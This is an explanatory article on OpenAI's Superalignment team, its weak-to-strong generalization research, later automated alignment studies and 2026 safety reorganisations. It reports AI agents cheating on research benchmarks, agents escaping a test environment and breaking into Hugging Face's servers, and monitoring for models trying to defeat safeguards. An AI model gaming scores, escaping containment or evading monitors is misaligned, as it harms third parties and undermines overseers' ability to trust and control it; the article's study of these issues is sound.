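According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, which means running a model rather than updating its weights in training. The monitoring covers training runs and tests in which advanced models use tools, and all tool use by a model called Astra. This compute goes to the ongoing supervision of current models, and the 20% is measured against the monitored activity, whereas the pledge was measured against all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The monitoring would presumably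 count as a safety effort under Altman's description of the pledge, but most of it probably would not count under the 2023 wording. However, the system also looks for attempts by models to defeat their safeguards, which is close to what the Superalignment team studied.

The second set came out in September 2026, when OpenAI published measurements of how its research organisation uses compute. After OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments that August, the GPUs allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI can evidently track its GPUs from week to week and is willing to publish some of the results. But it sorted these results by class of model, and testing the pledge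 would require figures sorted by the purpose of the work, going back to July 2023. The Next Web's article mentions no share for safety research.

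## What the team published and who continued the work

The Superalignment team published its main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, on 14 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return to OpenAI. In it, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to study the supervision of superintelligence before it exists. The paper's twelve authors include Leike, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner.

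### Small models in place of people

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a system far more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence. They hoped that training the large model on the small one's flawed labels would be enough to bring out abilities it already had. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor need not teach it that. But the large model might instead learn to copy the small model's mistakes.

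Each experiment had three steps. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They trained the large model, the "student", on those labels, mistakes included. Then they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling it could reach with perfect supervision. They called their measure of success the "performance gap recovered":

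performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 84%. The student has gained 24 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 0.8. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. On 22 sets of language tasks, covering areas such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the students almost always beat their teachers. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

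On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller, but close to nothing with the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, larger students recovered less, which is a bad sign for a method meant to keep working as models grow. Adding two models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next, improved the results. This resembles Leike's plan for each generation of AI to help align its successor, but in early tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on the third kind of task.

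The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several ChatGPT answers people will prefer. RLHF depends on such predictions, so this task was the closest to real alignment work. Its results were also the worst, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, raised that share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

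The most striking improvement came from a "confidence loss", a term in the training objective that rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they contradict the teacher's labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. With this change, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. When teacher and student were close in size, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. The confidence loss also works only if the student's judgement is better than the teacher's, which people could not assume of a system that might be deceiving them.

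Burns and colleagues acknowledged that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than the student models in these experiments copied a small model's errors. The students' training text also probably included something close to many of the answers, because people had written about the same subjects. No such text would exist for knowledge that only a superintelligence has. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, the image-recognition network Sutskever had helped to build, to supervise a newer vision model whose main training had used no labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

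They also did not use their reward models to train a chatbot, so the paper leaves open whether the gains would survive that step. The score treats all remaining errors alike, although random slips would matter much less than the same number of cases where the model misleads people. The researchers presented their methods as proofs of concept and concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work".

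### Later tests of the method

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, helps explain why the results varied so much. It gives mathematical limits on the student's error in classification tasks. The main constraints are the teacher's quality, including whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and how hard the student trains on the teacher's labels. Too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes, as Burns and colleagues had also seen.

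In 2026, the rival AI company Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents running on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The researchers included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper. Two of the team first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

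The models were small, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The agents also found ways to cheat. On a mathematics test, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. The best method carried over to new mathematics and coding data, but another strong one failed on code. When the researchers tried a third, which had recovered 78%, on a full-size Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to tell from noise. They suspected that they had not drawn out the large model's knowledge well enough. So far, the near-perfect score applies only to small models on one kind of data.

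### Grants and papers after the team closed

On the day the weak-to-strong paper appeared, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 to graduate students. The programme brought more people into the field but did not ease the team's own shortage of chips.

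Some of the team's research came out after OpenAI had closed the team. In June 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a way to search for recognisable concepts inside GPT-4. A note on the first page credits the "Superalignment Interpretability team", and Sutskever and Leike are listed as co-authors, although both had resigned by then.

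A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a few active features, chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Only 7% of the features were "dead", meaning that they never became active, whereas up to 90% could be dead without the team's precautions. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute, so the reconstruction was still missing much of what GPT-4 uses. Later that month OpenAI published another paper with Leike as an author, on models that write critiques of code, the kind of AI-assisted oversight he had described in 2023.

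These papers cannot show how much compute the team had. Kahn's sources complained about experiments they could not run, and those don't appear in publications. Failed runs and abandoned ideas, which use up much of a research budget, don't appear either. The published work also relied on GPT-4 and its smaller relatives, which OpenAI had already trained. A specialist might estimate the minimum compute used for the 16-million-feature autoencoder, but would still need OpenAI's total to express that as a share.

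### Where the members went

Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after he resigned. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, much the same programme as before. In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with superintelligence as its only planned product. That month Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that the US government would have to become involved. He then started an investment fund of the same name.

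Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment research after Leike but left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. His statement suggests that not everyone who left alignment work at OpenAI did so in protest, though he had led that work for less than three months and was a co-founder of the company.

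Many others left that summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. That group included people outside the Superalignment team, so his estimate does not show how many people the team lost. Goldman lists Burns, Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who all co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, among those who left. Counting the two leaders and the two researchers OpenAI fired in April, at least seven of the paper's twelve authors had left within nine months of its publication. Kokotajlo also said that some former members had moved to other OpenAI teams where they could do similar work.

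### One safety team or many

OpenAI presented the closure in 2024 as a way to integrate the team's work more deeply into its research. A reasonable argument for this is that researchers who train a model know it better than separate assessors do, and can fix a problem without having to persuade another department. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an article mostly critical of a later reorganisation, makes the related point that a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them.

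One argument for a separate team is Aschenbrenner's point that urgent products crowd out long-term research. A named team also gives regulators, reporters and employees someone to hold responsible for a decision, and outsiders can at least notice when a company closes the team.

Superalignment's history doesn't make a good case for either a separate alignment team or alignment researchers placed within product and research teams. The team was separate and still could not get the compute it asked for. Separation seems to be of limited use without a budget that executives cannot quietly withhold, but moving the researchers into other teams would not have given them such a budget either.

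### OpenAI's safety organisation since 2024

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in October 2024, when it closed the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell had worked, as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work went to the company's chief economist, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go.

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had set up the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, not to research how to control superintelligence, though Gizmodo described it as apparently the successor to Superalignment. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

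Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that same month that OpenAI was putting its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Glaese became vice president of research and safety, and the latest reports also identify her as head of alignment (Gizmodo, citing Wired). She had earlier commented on drafts of the weak-to-strong paper. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke, at first as interim head under Glaese. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

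In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not. Both agree that senior staff in existing teams now have separate responsibility for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said that they all report to Jain, whom it called its head of safety.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The three said that OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that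 OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He evidently did share something, and the dispute is about whether it was still sensitive. As in Aschenbrenner's case, the researchers described the problem as one of safety, while OpenAI described it as one of information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, so outsiders cannot check which rule anyone broke.

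The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase of this in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR and three other organisations assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### The automated alignment researcher in 2026

Under Leike's timetable, the team would have nearly finished its automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. By that summer, AI agents could do part of the job well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one GPU and used the score to choose what to try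 next.

Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement held on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the agents could learn from about 150 attempts at each problem, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents did no better when they started from the human ideas, which suggests they did not need that help on problems of this kind. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods and excluded those.

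Another experiment came close to the original plan of using one model to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already had some alignment training before the experiment, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

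All of this depended on having a score to improve. Much alignment research has none, and someone must first decide which questions are worth asking. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that skill with 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs, almost none of the models did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions, so part of its difficulty may be in comparing proposals that address the same question.

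Leike had expected that the industry would not automate some tasks on its own, including deciding which experiments to run. Checking the results may be even harder. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even AI systems that do research without intending to deceive could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company might then wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model.
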